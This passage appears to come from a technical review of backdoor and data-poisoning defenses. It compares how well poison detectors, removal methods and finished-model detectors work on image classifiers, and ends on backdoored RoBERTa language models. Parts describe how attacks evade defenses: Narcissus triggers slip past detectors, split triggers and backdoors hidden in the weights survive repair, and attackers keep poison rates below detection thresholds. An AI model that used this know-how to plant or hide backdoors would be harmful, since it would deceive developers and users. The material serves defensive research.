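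The Sleeper Agent comparison is harder to interpret. Spectral signatures fell from 87.6% to 39.2%, but the larger share of poisons could explain much of that drop. In a ten-class dataset, 5% of the images is half of the base class, and at that point the spectral signatures score stops distinguishing poisons from clean images. CT doesn't compare images with a class average, so its smaller drop, from 95.2% to 78.0%, is better evidence that fine-tuning has an effect. It isn't conclusive, because CT also did worse on some attacks when the share of poisons was high.

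The test conditions favoured some detectors over others. The reported rates imply that spectral signatures discarded 1.5 times as many examples as there were poisons, and a real developer wouldn't know how many poisons there were. CT, by contrast, received only 1,000 trusted images, although Pan and colleagues write that it needs at least 2,000.

The ASSET paper's abstract reports that ASSET's detection rate in transfer learning was 33.2 percentage points above the best earlier method. In the paper's CIFAR-10 results, the margin is smaller, at 26.8 points. ASSET averaged 97.2%, and Spectre, the best earlier detector, averaged 70.4%. The abstract's figure is close to the 33.4-point gap between ASSET and CT, whose average of 63.8% includes a zero on the blended attack. CT flagged no images in that test, clean or poisoned, which suggests that its settings were unsuitable. On STL-10, another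 ten-class dataset, CT caught 98.7% of the blended poisons and averaged 94.0% overall, against 96.8% for ASSET.

### Detection without labels

Self-supervised pre-training is harder for the earlier detectors because the images have no labels. STRIP and CT can't run in this setting. Pan and colleagues adapted the other five, for example by running spectral signatures on features from the self-supervised network. None of the five averaged above 26% across three attacks, while ASSET averaged 95%.

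A likely reason is that these detectors can no longer compare an image with others of its own class. When all the classes are pooled, the poisons make up a smaller share of the group, and the largest variation in the features is probably between natural categories such as animals and vehicles.

The low averages make the earlier methods look worse than they are, because two of the three attacks barely worked, and missing their poisons matters much less to a developer. The third attack, CTRL, hides its trigger in the image's colour frequencies and succeeded 81% of the time. Beatrix caught 73% of CTRL's poisons, and deleting the flagged images reduced the attack's success to 17%.

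### Do all the earlier detectors miss Narcissus?

Pan and colleagues state that all the earlier methods fail to detect Narcissus. In their from-scratch tests, six of the seven methods found none of its poisons, and the seventh, Beatrix, found 12%. But Narcissus used only 25 poisons (0.05% of the data), while the other attacks in the main comparison used at least 500. Some detectors might miss any attack as small as Narcissus.

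The researchers also ran BadNets and the blended attack with 25 poisons, though they didn't use these results to examine the claim about Narcissus. The table shows how many of the 25 poisons each detector found.

| Poisons found out of 25 | BadNets | Blended | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spectre | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Beatrix | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Activation clustering | 3 | 0 | 0 |
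| ABL | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| STRIP | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| CT | 24 | 23 | 0 |
| ASSET | 25 | 21 | 23 |

Spectral signatures missed the poisons from every attack, so its failure on Narcissus is little evidence that Narcissus is especially hard to detect. The same is largely true of Spectre and activation clustering. Beatrix did as well on Narcissus as on the blended attack. CT found none of the Narcissus poisons but nearly all of those from the other two attacks. The budget and trusted images were the same for all three attacks, so they can't explain the difference. The resemblance between the Narcissus trigger and the base class is a much better explanation.

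ABL's failure also seems to come from the attack itself. When Zeng and colleagues raised the number of Narcissus poisons to 250, three of the 500 images ABL flagged were poisons, and flagging 500 at random would find two or three.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that how easily poisoned images can be found depends on both the attack and the fraction of the data that is poisoned. The paper uses a silhouette score to measure how well poisoned and clean images separate in feature space. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when the groups overlap. With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the score was 0.36 for BadNets and −0.01 for Narcissus. With 5% poisoned, the score for Narcissus rose to 0.49. The backdoor succeeded at least 98.9% of the time in all three cases, so an attacker who uses more Narcissus poisons than necessary makes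 them easier to find while barely improving the attack's success rate.

Overlap in feature space can also mean that the attack failed. In the same study, an attack designed to reduce separation scored −0.05 on a ten-class ImageNet subset but succeeded less than 1% of the time. The ranking of attacks by separation also changed with the architecture. Results on ResNet-18 agreed well with those on VGG16, another convolutional network, but much less with those on a vision transformer.

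One earlier detector, not among the seven, did catch Narcissus by looking for fine, high-frequency detail in the images. Zeng and colleagues found that it caught all the poisons of the basic attack, but 59% when they restricted the trigger to smoother patterns. The smoother version succeeded 90% of the time, but the attacker had to poison 0.8% of the data, sixteen times as much as in the basic attack. Because this detector doesn't use the victim's features, changes in the training mode shouldn't affect its scores.

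### Rare poisons and false alarms

For Narcissus, ASSET had a TPR of 92% and an FPR of 0.34%. With 25 poisons in 50,000 images, the expected numbers are

$$0.92\times25=23\ \text{poisons found},\qquad 0.0034\times49{,}975\approx170\ \text{false alarms}$$

Only about 12% of the flagged images are therefore poisons. In general, if $\pi$ is the poisoned share of the data, the share of flags that are correct is

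$$\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

For half the flags to be correct with the same TPR, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.05%.

If the developer deletes the flagged images, losing 170 clean ones out of 50,000 does almost no harm. After ASSET's filtering, the attack's success fell from 99.7% to 9.7%, and clean accuracy stayed at 94.9%. But the number of flags is weak evidence that anyone has attacked the dataset. At the same false positive rate, a clean dataset would produce about 170 flags, give or take 13, compared with about 193 for the poisoned one.

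Counting flags by class would help. If the false alarms were spread evenly, nine classes would have about 17 flags each and the bird class would have about 40, a gap that would rarely occur by chance.

Less precise detectors flag many more clean images. The method in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024), which measures how stable a prediction is when the pixel values are scaled, can reach a TPR of 100% with an FPR of 20%. In the example above, it would find all 25 poisons but also flag almost 10,000 clean images. For the frequency-based detector, the published accuracies are consistent with an FPR of about 3.3% on a test set with equal numbers of clean and poisoned images. At that rate, it would flag about 1,650 clean images in the same example.

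In the from-scratch tests, spectral signatures caught 95.6% of 2,500 BadNets poisons, but the attack still had a 48% success rate with the remaining 110. Spectre caught all but one of the clean-label backdoor's 500 poisons, yet the reported success rate afterwards is 100%, which looks like an error.

### How well does ASSET hold up?

ASSET depends more on the quality of its trusted images than on their number. In tests with 5% BadNets poisons, ten trusted images were enough for a TPR of 98%. When Pan and colleagues put one poison into a trusted set of 1,000, the TPR fell from 99.5% to 85.4%, and with ten poisons it was 0.16%. The trusted images also have to resemble the suspect data. CIFAR-100 images worked almost as well as CIFAR-10 images, but with traffic signs, ASSET flagged every clean image and no poisons.

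An attacker who knows ASSET's full design can add noise that lowers the poisons' scores. This cut the true positive rate on Narcissus to 36%, but the noise also damaged the trigger, and the attack succeeded only 25% of the time even without a defense. BadNets remained more effective, succeeding 58% of the time after filtering. When the attacker didn't know the defender's architecture, no attack succeeded more than 9% of the time after filtering.

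Tests by other researchers confirm ASSET's result on Narcissus but not its consistency. *RPP* (2026), which proposes a detector for datasets with classes of unequal size, includes these comparisons:

| | Narcissus, TPR | Narcissus, FPR | Sleeper Agent, TPR | Sleeper Agent, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET, Pan and colleagues | 92.0% | 0.34% | 96.6% | 0.39% |
| ASSET, *RPP* | 92.1% | 4.3% | 52.9% | 15.4% |
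| CT, Pan and colleagues | 0.0% | 5.5% | 95.2% | 5.4% |
| CT, *RPP* | 22.1% | 17.5% | 82.1% | 11.2% |

ASSET's TPR on Narcissus is almost identical in the two studies, but the higher FPR would raise the number of false alarms from 170 to about 2,150. On Sleeper Agent, ASSET did far worse than in the original tests and also worse than CT. Unequal class sizes may be part of the reason, since they make it harder for the trusted images to match the clean part of the suspect data. CT caught 22.1% of the poisoned images on Narcissus but also flagged 17.5% of the clean ones, which is barely better than flagging at random. None of the earlier detectors tested in *RPP* did better on Narcissus, which suggests that the attack is hard for them to detect.

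Detection results also depend on the network. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that ASSET's results on a variant of ResNet-18 differed from the published ones. When the researchers switched to the standard ResNet-18 that ASSET's developers recommend, ASSET caught more of the poisons from BadNets, the blended attack and one other attack. The two networks have nearly the same structure, so a developer using a very different network should test ASSET on planted poisons before relying on it.

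For self-supervised models, *DeDe* (2024) found that ASSET detected the BadEncoder attack well but did worse on CTRL, where Pan and colleagues had found that it caught 97% of the poisoned examples. ASSET failed completely on a backdoor against CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions.

### A score that reverses as poisons increase

CLIP models train on millions of image-caption pairs from the web, without class labels. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that general methods for detecting outliers often worked better on such data than dedicated backdoor detectors. One is the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are:

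$$\text{SLOF}_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $N_k(x)$ contains the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$ in feature space, and $d_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest. Another score, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th neighbour, a standard estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x)=-\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\Big)^{-1}$$

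Huang and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. They took random batches of 2,048 examples, set $k$ to 16, and varied the share of poisoned examples for an attack that pairs a small patch with false captions.

| Poisoned share | Expected poisons per batch | AUC of LID | AUC of SLOF |
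|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 69.8% | 100% |
| 1% | 20 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 5% | 102 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 205 | 1.2% | 63.0% |
| 10%, with $k=256$ | 205 | 0.0% | 100% |

LID's AUC fell from nearly 100% to near 0%. An AUC of 0% means that every poisoned example scored below every clean one, so reversing the score would have found them all. But a developer who doesn't know what share of the data is poisoned can't tell whether high or low scores indicate poison.

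The formula suggests why this happens. A lone poison is far from everything else, so its nearest neighbours are all at similar distances, the logarithms are close to zero, and the estimate is high. When there are many poisons, each one's nearest neighbours are mostly other poisons at more varied distances, so the estimate falls.

SLOF failed only at 10%, and it recovered when $k$ was larger than the number of poisons in the batch. But $k$ doesn't always have to be that large, since SLOF also worked with $k = 16$ and about 100 poisons per batch.

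In the clean-label version of the attack, the patch appears only on images whose captions already mention the attacker's chosen object, a banana. With 0.07% of the data poisoned, SLOF's AUC was 97.1% when the image network was a ResNet-50 and 71.5% when it was a vision transformer. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on the ResNet-50 and 19% on the transformer, so the AUC may be lower partly because the transformer hardly learned the backdoor. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to clean the data and then training any other network on what remains.

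Even on the ResNet-50, catching 95% of the clean-label poisons would mean flagging 11% of the clean pairs. Developers of web-scale models may accept this because so much of their data is poor. When Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs that scored as most suspicious on a measure related to SLOF, the clean-label attack's success rate fell from 95% to 0%, while clean accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 17.1% to 16.7%. The flagged images included many placeholders for deleted pictures and 798 similar birthday-cake images with the same caption, which appeared to have created a backdoor by accident.

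### What a guarantee of detection can promise

Pan and colleagues argue that a perfect detector always exists if poisons never occur naturally among clean data. The lowest possible average error for telling two distributions $P$ and $Q$ apart, when examples from each are equally likely, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\big(1-\text{TV}(P,Q)\big)$$

where the total variation distance TV is 1 when the distributions don't overlap, making the error zero. But this doesn't tell a developer how to find the perfect detector from 1,000 trusted images.

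In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) present a poisoning test whose guarantee holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. They prove that an effective trigger attack on labelled data creates a statistical dependence between the poisoned and clean data, which a fast algorithm can detect. On CIFAR data, their test had slightly lower false negative and false positive rates than the best earlier method they compared it with. The guarantee covers only sources that were once clean, and it means only that the test will do better than guessing at whether someone has since poisoned them.

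## Do defenses applied during or after training hold up when the setup changes?

Most defenses applied during or after training don't hold up when the setup changes, at least with their default settings. Abad and colleagues ran 16 backdoor defenses on three datasets. On ImageNet, every defense applied during or after training left the attacks working, ruined the classifier or failed to finish. Only Metasift, which picks out a clean subset of the data before training, succeeded there. But on CIFAR-100, it cut the classifier's accuracy to 13%, even when the data contained no poison.

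A training-time defense changes how a network learns from data that may contain poisons. A removal defense is meant to erase the backdoor from a trained network, usually with a small set of trusted images. A finished-model detector only checks whether a trained network has a backdoor. These defenses target backdoors, so the results don't apply directly to triggerless attacks.

### What defense papers usually test

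Defenses are usually tested in a narrow range of setups, according to a survey of 183 papers by Abad and colleagues. Over 73% of the defenses were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and about 20% on ImageNet. (Abad and colleagues write in their conclusion that 73% were tested "only" on the two small datasets, but most papers used three datasets, so "only" is probably a mistake.) The attacked model was usually a ResNet. The most common attacks were BadNets and the blended trigger, both with false labels, and clean-label attacks were rare. The five most common attacks all date from 2021 or earlier.

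About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and tries to get around it. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. Only about 5% of all the papers reported how long the defense takes to run.

A high published score for a defense therefore usually comes from tests with a ResNet, small images and false labels. Abad and colleagues tested how much of that success carries over to other conditions.

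### The same defenses on harder data

They trained four networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The attacks were BadNets, the blended trigger, WaNet (which warps the image slightly), AdvDoor (which uses a pattern optimized to fool networks) and Narcissus (the only clean-label attack). The poisoned share was 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20%, and they also ran every defense on clean data. They ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing, and 2,798 gave usable results for the main comparison.

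The ASR after a defense has to be compared with the ASR without one. On CIFAR-100, without a defense, attacks succeeded 74% of the time on average, ranging from 43% for WaNet to 99% for AdvDoor. A defense that leaves WaNet at 40% has therefore lowered its ASR by only 3 percentage points. Networks trained on clean data without a defense averaged 80% accuracy.

The table gives results for seven defenses on CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and networks. Each pair is the remaining ASR followed by clean accuracy.

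| Defense | Accuracy with no poison | 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 68% | 32% / 65% | 33% / 65% | 21% / 62% | 25% / 62% |
| PDB | 72% | 34% / 65% | 37% / 65% | 22% / 62% | 21% / 61% |
| Trap and Replace | 55% | 27% / 55% | 18% / 55% | 18% / 53% | 18% / 48% |
| I-BAU | 40% | 25% / 39% | 25% / 40% | 26% / 39% | 26% / 38% |
| Spectral signatures | 69% | 41% / 54% | 64% / 58% | 80% / 55% | 95% / 47% |
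| Metasift | 13% | 8% / 13% | 23% / 12% | 48% / 12% | 68% / 9% |
| AIBD | 4% | 0% / 4% | 0% / 3% | 17% / 3% | 23% / 3% |

AIBD has the lowest ASR at 0.5% and 1%, but its networks can hardly classify anything, so ASR alone would be misleading. NAD and PDB give the best compromise between low ASR and accuracy. NAD (neural attention distillation) fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network on trusted images, then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal activity. In PDB, the developer plants a backdoor to counteract the attacker's.

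The undefended attack success rate (ASR) isn't broken down by poison rate, so a low ASR with NAD at 0.5% poisoning could partly reflect weak attacks. The ASR with BadExpert, a defense that tries to recognise triggered inputs while the model is in use, is a rough substitute for the undefended ASR because BadExpert barely hindered the attacks. It was 67% at 0.5% poisoning and 99% at 20%. Compared with those figures, NAD probably cut the ASR by about half at 0.5% and about three quarters at 20%.

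NAD and PDB both seem to improve as the poisoning rate rises from 1% to 5%, but the mix of attacks also changes. Narcissus is missing from the higher rates because a whole CIFAR-100 class is only 1% of the data. If all five attacks count equally and Narcissus kept its average undefended ASR of 69% under NAD, dropping it would lower NAD's average ASR from 33% to 24% with no change in the defense. That would account for most of the fall to 21%.

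How well a defense worked also depended on the network. Trap and Replace, which is meant to confine the backdoor to a replaceable part of the network, left an ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121 and about 51% on ViT-B/16. Without a defense, the average ASR on these two networks was almost the same, at 75% and 77%, so the gap comes from the defense.

Trap and Replace gave the most usable result against Narcissus on CIFAR-100, with an attack success rate (ASR) of about 22% and accuracy of about 53%. AIBD and Metasift lowered the ASR further but reduced accuracy to single digits. These are the only clean-label results in the main comparison because Narcissus failed on the other two datasets even without a defense, with an ASR of about 0.1% on MNIST and at most 2% on ImageNet.

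### What went wrong on ImageNet

Metasift kept ImageNet accuracy at about 71%, close to the 69% average for clean training without a defense. It stopped almost all of the BadNets, blended and WaNet attacks. The other defenses failed in different ways.

| Defense on ImageNet | Accuracy with no poison | Accuracy with 1% poisoned | ASR with 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 70.9% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
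| BadExpert | 78.7% | 76.8% | 57.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 0.1% | 16.0% | 84.6% |
| Trap and Replace | 14.7% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| I-BAU | 1.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| ABL | 69.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| NAD | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |

With 1,000 classes, a network that gives every image the same label scores 0.1% accuracy. Its ASR is 100% if that label is the attacker's and 0% otherwise, so NAD's 50.0% probably means that half of its runs gave every image the attacker's label. NAD's ASR was also 50.0% on data with no poison, so a backdoor did not cause it. A label chosen at random would match the attacker's in only about one run in 1,000, which makes a numerical or software fault more likely.

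The defenses PDB, AIBD and compatibility clustering didn't finish within ten hours. Some ImageNet runs failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory. A developer with more time or a better implementation might get results from these methods.

Abad and colleagues also measured how much a defense's ASR changes from one dataset to another. For defense $d$, they average the deviation from its mean over datasets $D_i$ and experiments $e$:

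$$\text{MADS}_d=\frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\big|\text{ASR}_{d,e}^{D_i}-\mu_{d,e}\big|$$

Here $E$ is the number of experiments, $|D|$ is the number of datasets and $\mu_{d,e}$ is the mean ASR over them. A low score is supposed to indicate a consistent defense. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB scored best, but the first two had very low accuracy on ImageNet and PDB had no ImageNet results. The measure leaves out clean accuracy, so a defense can score well by making every network inaccurate.

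Results also varied between repeated runs of the same test. Abad and colleagues ran each defense ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100, with ResNet-18 and 0.5% of the data poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the attack success rate (ASR) fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. A difference of a few points between two defenses in single runs is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

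### Would tuning have rescued these defenses?

Abad and colleagues kept the settings in each defense's published code. They argue that this is fair and realistic, because most papers give no method for choosing settings in an unfamiliar situation, but accept that it "may (and probably did)" make several defenses look worse than they are. Metasift's results support this concern. Metasift preserved a 1,000-class classifier but wrecked a 100-class one, probably because it was badly configured for the second.

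Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, instead tuned every defense. The defender uses the trusted images to plant a BadNets backdoor in their own model. Because they know the trigger, they can measure the ASR and search for the settings that lower it most. Lukas and Kerschbaum repeated this search for each dataset, architecture and amount of trusted data. They stopped a defense once it had lowered clean accuracy by more than two percentage points, and counted a model as repaired if the ASR was at most 5%.

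Their own removal method, based on a technique called pivotal tuning, starts from the suspect weights $\tilde\theta$ and looks for nearby weights $\theta$ that represent the classes differently:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{trusted}}(\theta)+\lambda_S\,S(\tilde\theta,\theta)+\lambda_P\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|_2$$

The first term keeps the network accurate on the trusted images and the last keeps the weights close to where they started. The middle term uses the average features of each class, $C_i$ before the repair and $\hat C_i$ after it:

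$$S=\sum_{i<j}\Big[\cos\big(C_i-C_j,\;\hat C_i-\hat C_j\big)+\cos\big(\hat C_i,\hat C_j\big)\Big]$$

Lowering $S$ changes the directions between classes. The trusted images keep the clean classes aligned with the new directions, but nothing realigns the trigger, so its link to the attacker's class should weaken.

The table shows the remaining ASR on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The percentages in the headings are the amount of trusted data, as a share of the training set.

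| Attack | No defense | Pivotal tuning, 1% | Weight decay, 1% | Weight decay, 5% | NAD, 1% | NAD, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 3% | 13% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| Adaptive blend | 94% | 0% | 45% | 9% | 100% | 12% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 98% | 1% | 64% | 13% | 95% | 95% |
| ReFool | 38% | 3% | 6% | 6% | 26% | 18% |

With 5% trusted data, weight decay (ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty on large weights) removed most of the clean-label backdoor, while the more elaborate NAD removed almost none of it. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

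NAD did well with default settings in one study and badly with tuned settings in the other. Lukas and Kerschbaum's two-point limit on accuracy loss probably explains much of the difference. In the CIFAR-100 tests, NAD lowered accuracy by about 12 points even on clean data, and a defender following that limit would have stopped it long before then. The datasets and implementations also differed. Tuning on the wrong attack can't explain the bad result, because NAD failed even on BadNets, the attack used for tuning.

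The description of a defense test should therefore include the maximum allowed loss of accuracy, along with the network and the poison rate. Lukas and Kerschbaum knew of no earlier backdoor defense paper that had set such a limit.

Lukas and Kerschbaum's own method also needed more trusted data or lost more accuracy on models that were harder to repair. On ImageNet, 1% trusted data left an ASR of 20% for BadNets and 48% for another attack, while 2.5% was enough to repair every ResNet-18. Fully repairing CLIP often lowered accuracy by more than two points, and by as many as eight. They attribute this to larger models and datasets, but CLIP also differs from ResNet-18 in architecture and pre-training task, so the cause is uncertain.

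Two attacks designed with knowledge of the repair method defeated it, even when the repair used 5% trusted data. The first requires only the ability to poison data. The attacker splits the trigger into eight patterns, puts one in each poisoned image, and uses several together at test time. The repair weakens each pattern's effect without removing it, and the ASR with combined patterns stayed at 35% or more. In the second attack, which requires control of training, the attacker hides the backdoor in a small random part of the weights. This kept the ASR at 75% or more.

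### Does the network recover the right answer?

Lowering the ASR doesn't guarantee that the network classifies triggered images correctly. If a triggered truck was labelled "deer" before the defense and "ship" after it, the attack has failed but the answer is still wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that receive their true label. An image can't receive both the attacker's label and the true one, so

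$$\text{ASR}+\text{robust accuracy}\le 1$$

and the gap between this sum and 1 is the share of triggered images with some other wrong label.

On PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, with 5% of the data poisoned, this gap grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) to traffic signs (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and TinyImageNet (200). Wu and colleagues think recovering the right label is harder when there are more candidates. Lower accuracy on the harder datasets probably contributes, since a network that misclassifies many clean images will also misclassify many triggered ones. A defense that restores the correct label on CIFAR-10 may only replace one wrong label with another on a dataset with more classes.

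### When more poison makes a backdoor easier to remove

Wu and colleagues tested four defenses based on fine-tuning, including NAD and plain fine-tuning on trusted images. On CIFAR-10, the ASR that remained after these defenses first rose with the poison rate and then fell sharply, so the most heavily poisoned networks were not the hardest to clean.

Their explanation concerns how well the network already fits clean images. Fine-tuning changes the weights only as far as the network makes errors on the trusted images. For one image with predicted probabilities $p$ and a correct label written as a vector $e_y$ (1 for the true class, 0 elsewhere), the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the class scores $z$ is

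$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=p-e_y$$

When the network is almost certain of the right answer, the gradient is close to zero, so the weights hardly change and the backdoor remains.

Wu and colleagues tested this with the clean-label backdoor. With 5% of the data poisoned, the network scored 99% on the trusted images before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changed its internal activity only slightly. With 10% poisoned, the network scored only 92% before fine-tuning, its internal activity changed much more, and the backdoor weakened.

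For a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, however, poisoning 10% of the data means altering every image in the base class, so the network had seen no clean image of that class. Turner and colleagues had already found that clean accuracy drops in this situation. If the network still scored 99% on the other nine classes, an overall score of 92% means it recognised only about 29% of the base class. Fine-tuning therefore had a large and obvious error to correct. Attackers rarely control every image of a class, so this result has little practical use for clean-label attacks. Attacks with false labels leave clean images in every class, so their similar curves need another explanation, such as the general loss of fit that Wu and colleagues propose.

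Lukas and Kerschbaum seem to have found the opposite, since more BadNets poisons made their CIFAR-10 models harder to repair. Repairing a network trained on 10 poisoned images lowered its accuracy by about one point, and repairing one trained on 2,000 lowered it by nearly two. But 2,000 images are only 4% of the data, so their tests may have covered only the range where adding poisons makes repair harder.

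The poison rate affects other defenses for different reasons. Defenses that first filter out suspicious images usually left a higher ASR at higher poison rates, probably because they missed more poisons. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which isolates the images that the network learns fastest and then trains the network to unlearn them, left a lower ASR at higher rates. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Wu and colleagues had ABL isolate 500 CIFAR-10 images under the clean-label backdoor. With 10% of the data poisoned, all 500 were poisons, but with 5% poisoned, none were.

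Picking 500 images at random from the second dataset would have found about 25 poisons. Finding none suggests that the network learned the poisons more slowly than ordinary images, the reverse of what ABL assumes. This makes sense because the attack deliberately makes its base images hard to recognise, so the network could learn the class from ordinary images first when those were still available.

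### Detectors that judge a finished model

A company that buys or downloads a trained model often can't inspect the training data. Finished-model detectors look for traces of a backdoor in the network itself. Neural Cleanse, an early example, tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class $t$. It searches for a pattern $q$ and a mask $m$, which marks where to apply the pattern, that turn images from other classes into class $t$:

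$$\min_{m,q}\;\sum_x L\big(h((1-m)\odot x+m\odot q),\,t\big)+\gamma\|m\|_1$$

Here $h$ is the network, $L$ is its loss, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty on large masks. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the rest, the detector flags that class as the attacker's target.

MMBD, a later detector, makes no assumption about the trigger's form. For each class, it looks for the input that gives that class the largest lead over its nearest rival:

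$$\max_x\Big[g_t(x)-\max_{k\ne t}g_k(x)\Big]$$

where $g_k$ is the network's score for class $k$. A network tends to overfit to a trigger, so the attacker's class should have an unusually large lead. But a class with very distinctive natural features can also have a large lead, and a weak backdoor may not stand out against it.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) addresses this with CSO, a method that adds a penalty for inputs that share features with clean images of class $t$. With these natural features suppressed, an ordinary class should lose most of its lead, while a backdoored class should keep the part that comes from the trigger. CSO needs about ten clean images per class.

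They also tested detectors at poison rates near the lowest at which each attack still worked. BadNets needed only 0.1% of CIFAR-10, or 50 images, to reach an ASR of 99.9%. At that rate, the detector UNICORN identified the backdoor and its class 54% of the time, compared with 95% in its original paper, where 5% of the data were poisoned. Another detector, BTI-DBF, did so 72% of the time instead of 100%.

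These tests came from different research groups, so they differed in more than the poison rate. Yang and colleagues used only ten models per attack and ran each detector five times on every model, so a detection rate near 50% has a standard error between 7 and 16 points, depending on how much the five runs agree. UNICORN's drop is large even compared with that error, but BTI-DBF's is less certain.

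Tests of MMBD within the one study give better evidence that the rate matters.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Lower poison rate | MMBD, lower rate | MMBD with CSO, lower rate | MMBD, 10% poisoned | MMBD with CSO, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 30% | 76% | 78% | 100% |
| WaNet | 5% | 90% | 88% | 98% | 96% |
| Input-aware trigger | 5% | 76% | 84% | 88% | 96% |
| Bpp (altered colours) | 1% | 0% | 36% | 66% | 88% |

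Detection was better at 10% in every case. For the clean-label backdoor, the comparison is again between poisoning half of the base class and poisoning all of it, so neither figure applies to an attacker who can poison only a small share of the data.

Other clean-label attacks gave very different results. MMBD always detected SIG, which overlays a faint wave pattern, but it detected Narcissus only 16% of the time. CSO raised the detection rate for Narcissus to 56%. In separate tests by Abad and colleagues, Narcissus also evaded the detectors Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN. Narcissus's trigger resembles natural features of the base class, so methods that search the network for something foreign are less likely to detect it.

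Detection also depends on the architecture, most clearly for an attack that Yang and colleagues designed. The attacker mislabels triggered images from one class and keeps the correct labels on other triggered images, so the network learns to misclassify triggered images only from the chosen class. MMBD with CSO detected this version of BadNets 70% of the time on ResNet-18, 36% on VGG-16 and 20% on a vision transformer.

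#### False alarms on clean models

A high detection rate can come with many false alarms. BTI-DBF with its basic threshold flagged every clean CIFAR-10 model as backdoored, and UNICORN flagged 48% of them. A stricter threshold lowered BTI-DBF's false alarms to 60%, but it then detected the BadNets backdoor only 12% of the time. On TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse detected every BadNets model but also flagged 90% of the clean ones.

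MMBD with CSO had far fewer false alarms, flagging 4% of clean models on CIFAR-10, 14% on traffic signs and 12% on TinyImageNet. Even 4% may be too many if backdoors are rare. If one model in 100 has a BadNets backdoor and the detector catches 92% of them, as it did on CIFAR-10, only about 19% of the flagged models would be backdoored. A company would need a second check before rejecting a flagged model.

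#### Attackers who stay below the threshold

Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that studies should test removal and detection together, because an attacker who adds more poisoned samples to survive a repair also becomes easier to detect. Their detector reconstructs triggers by comparing a network with its repaired version. With five BadNets images in CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 69% and the detector's AUC was 0.56, barely better than guessing. With 20 images, the success rate was 99% and the AUC was 0.80.

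A version of BadNets with correct labels needed 750 images to reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%, and the detector's AUC against it was 0.81. Here the clean-label attacker gained nothing against this kind of detector, because the weaker attack needed so many more images. The stronger clean-label backdoor of Turner and colleagues reached an ASR of 98% with 500 images and was harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.68. On ImageNet, its ASR was 46% and the detector's AUC was only 0.55, but Lukas and Kerschbaum had to repeat each of the 500 poisons 50 times during training to reach that ASR.

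#### Training intensity in language models

How strongly a network learns a backdoor depends on more than the number of poisoned examples. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) also varied the learning rate and the length of training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify film reviews or hate speech and planted backdoors with false labels. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

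The moderate setting used 3% poisoned data and a learning rate of 0.00001, and training stopped once the attack success rate (ASR) reached 70%. The conservative setting used 0.5% poisoned data, half that learning rate, and the same stopping rule. The aggressive setting used five times the moderate learning rate, and training ran for 200 epochs.

They tested two detectors that reconstruct triggers, PICCOLO and DBS, and a classifier trained on summary statistics of the weights, such as each layer's average and largest weight, from 100 clean and backdoored models. All three had done well on 140 models from TrojAI, a backdoor detection competition, where they detected between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models.

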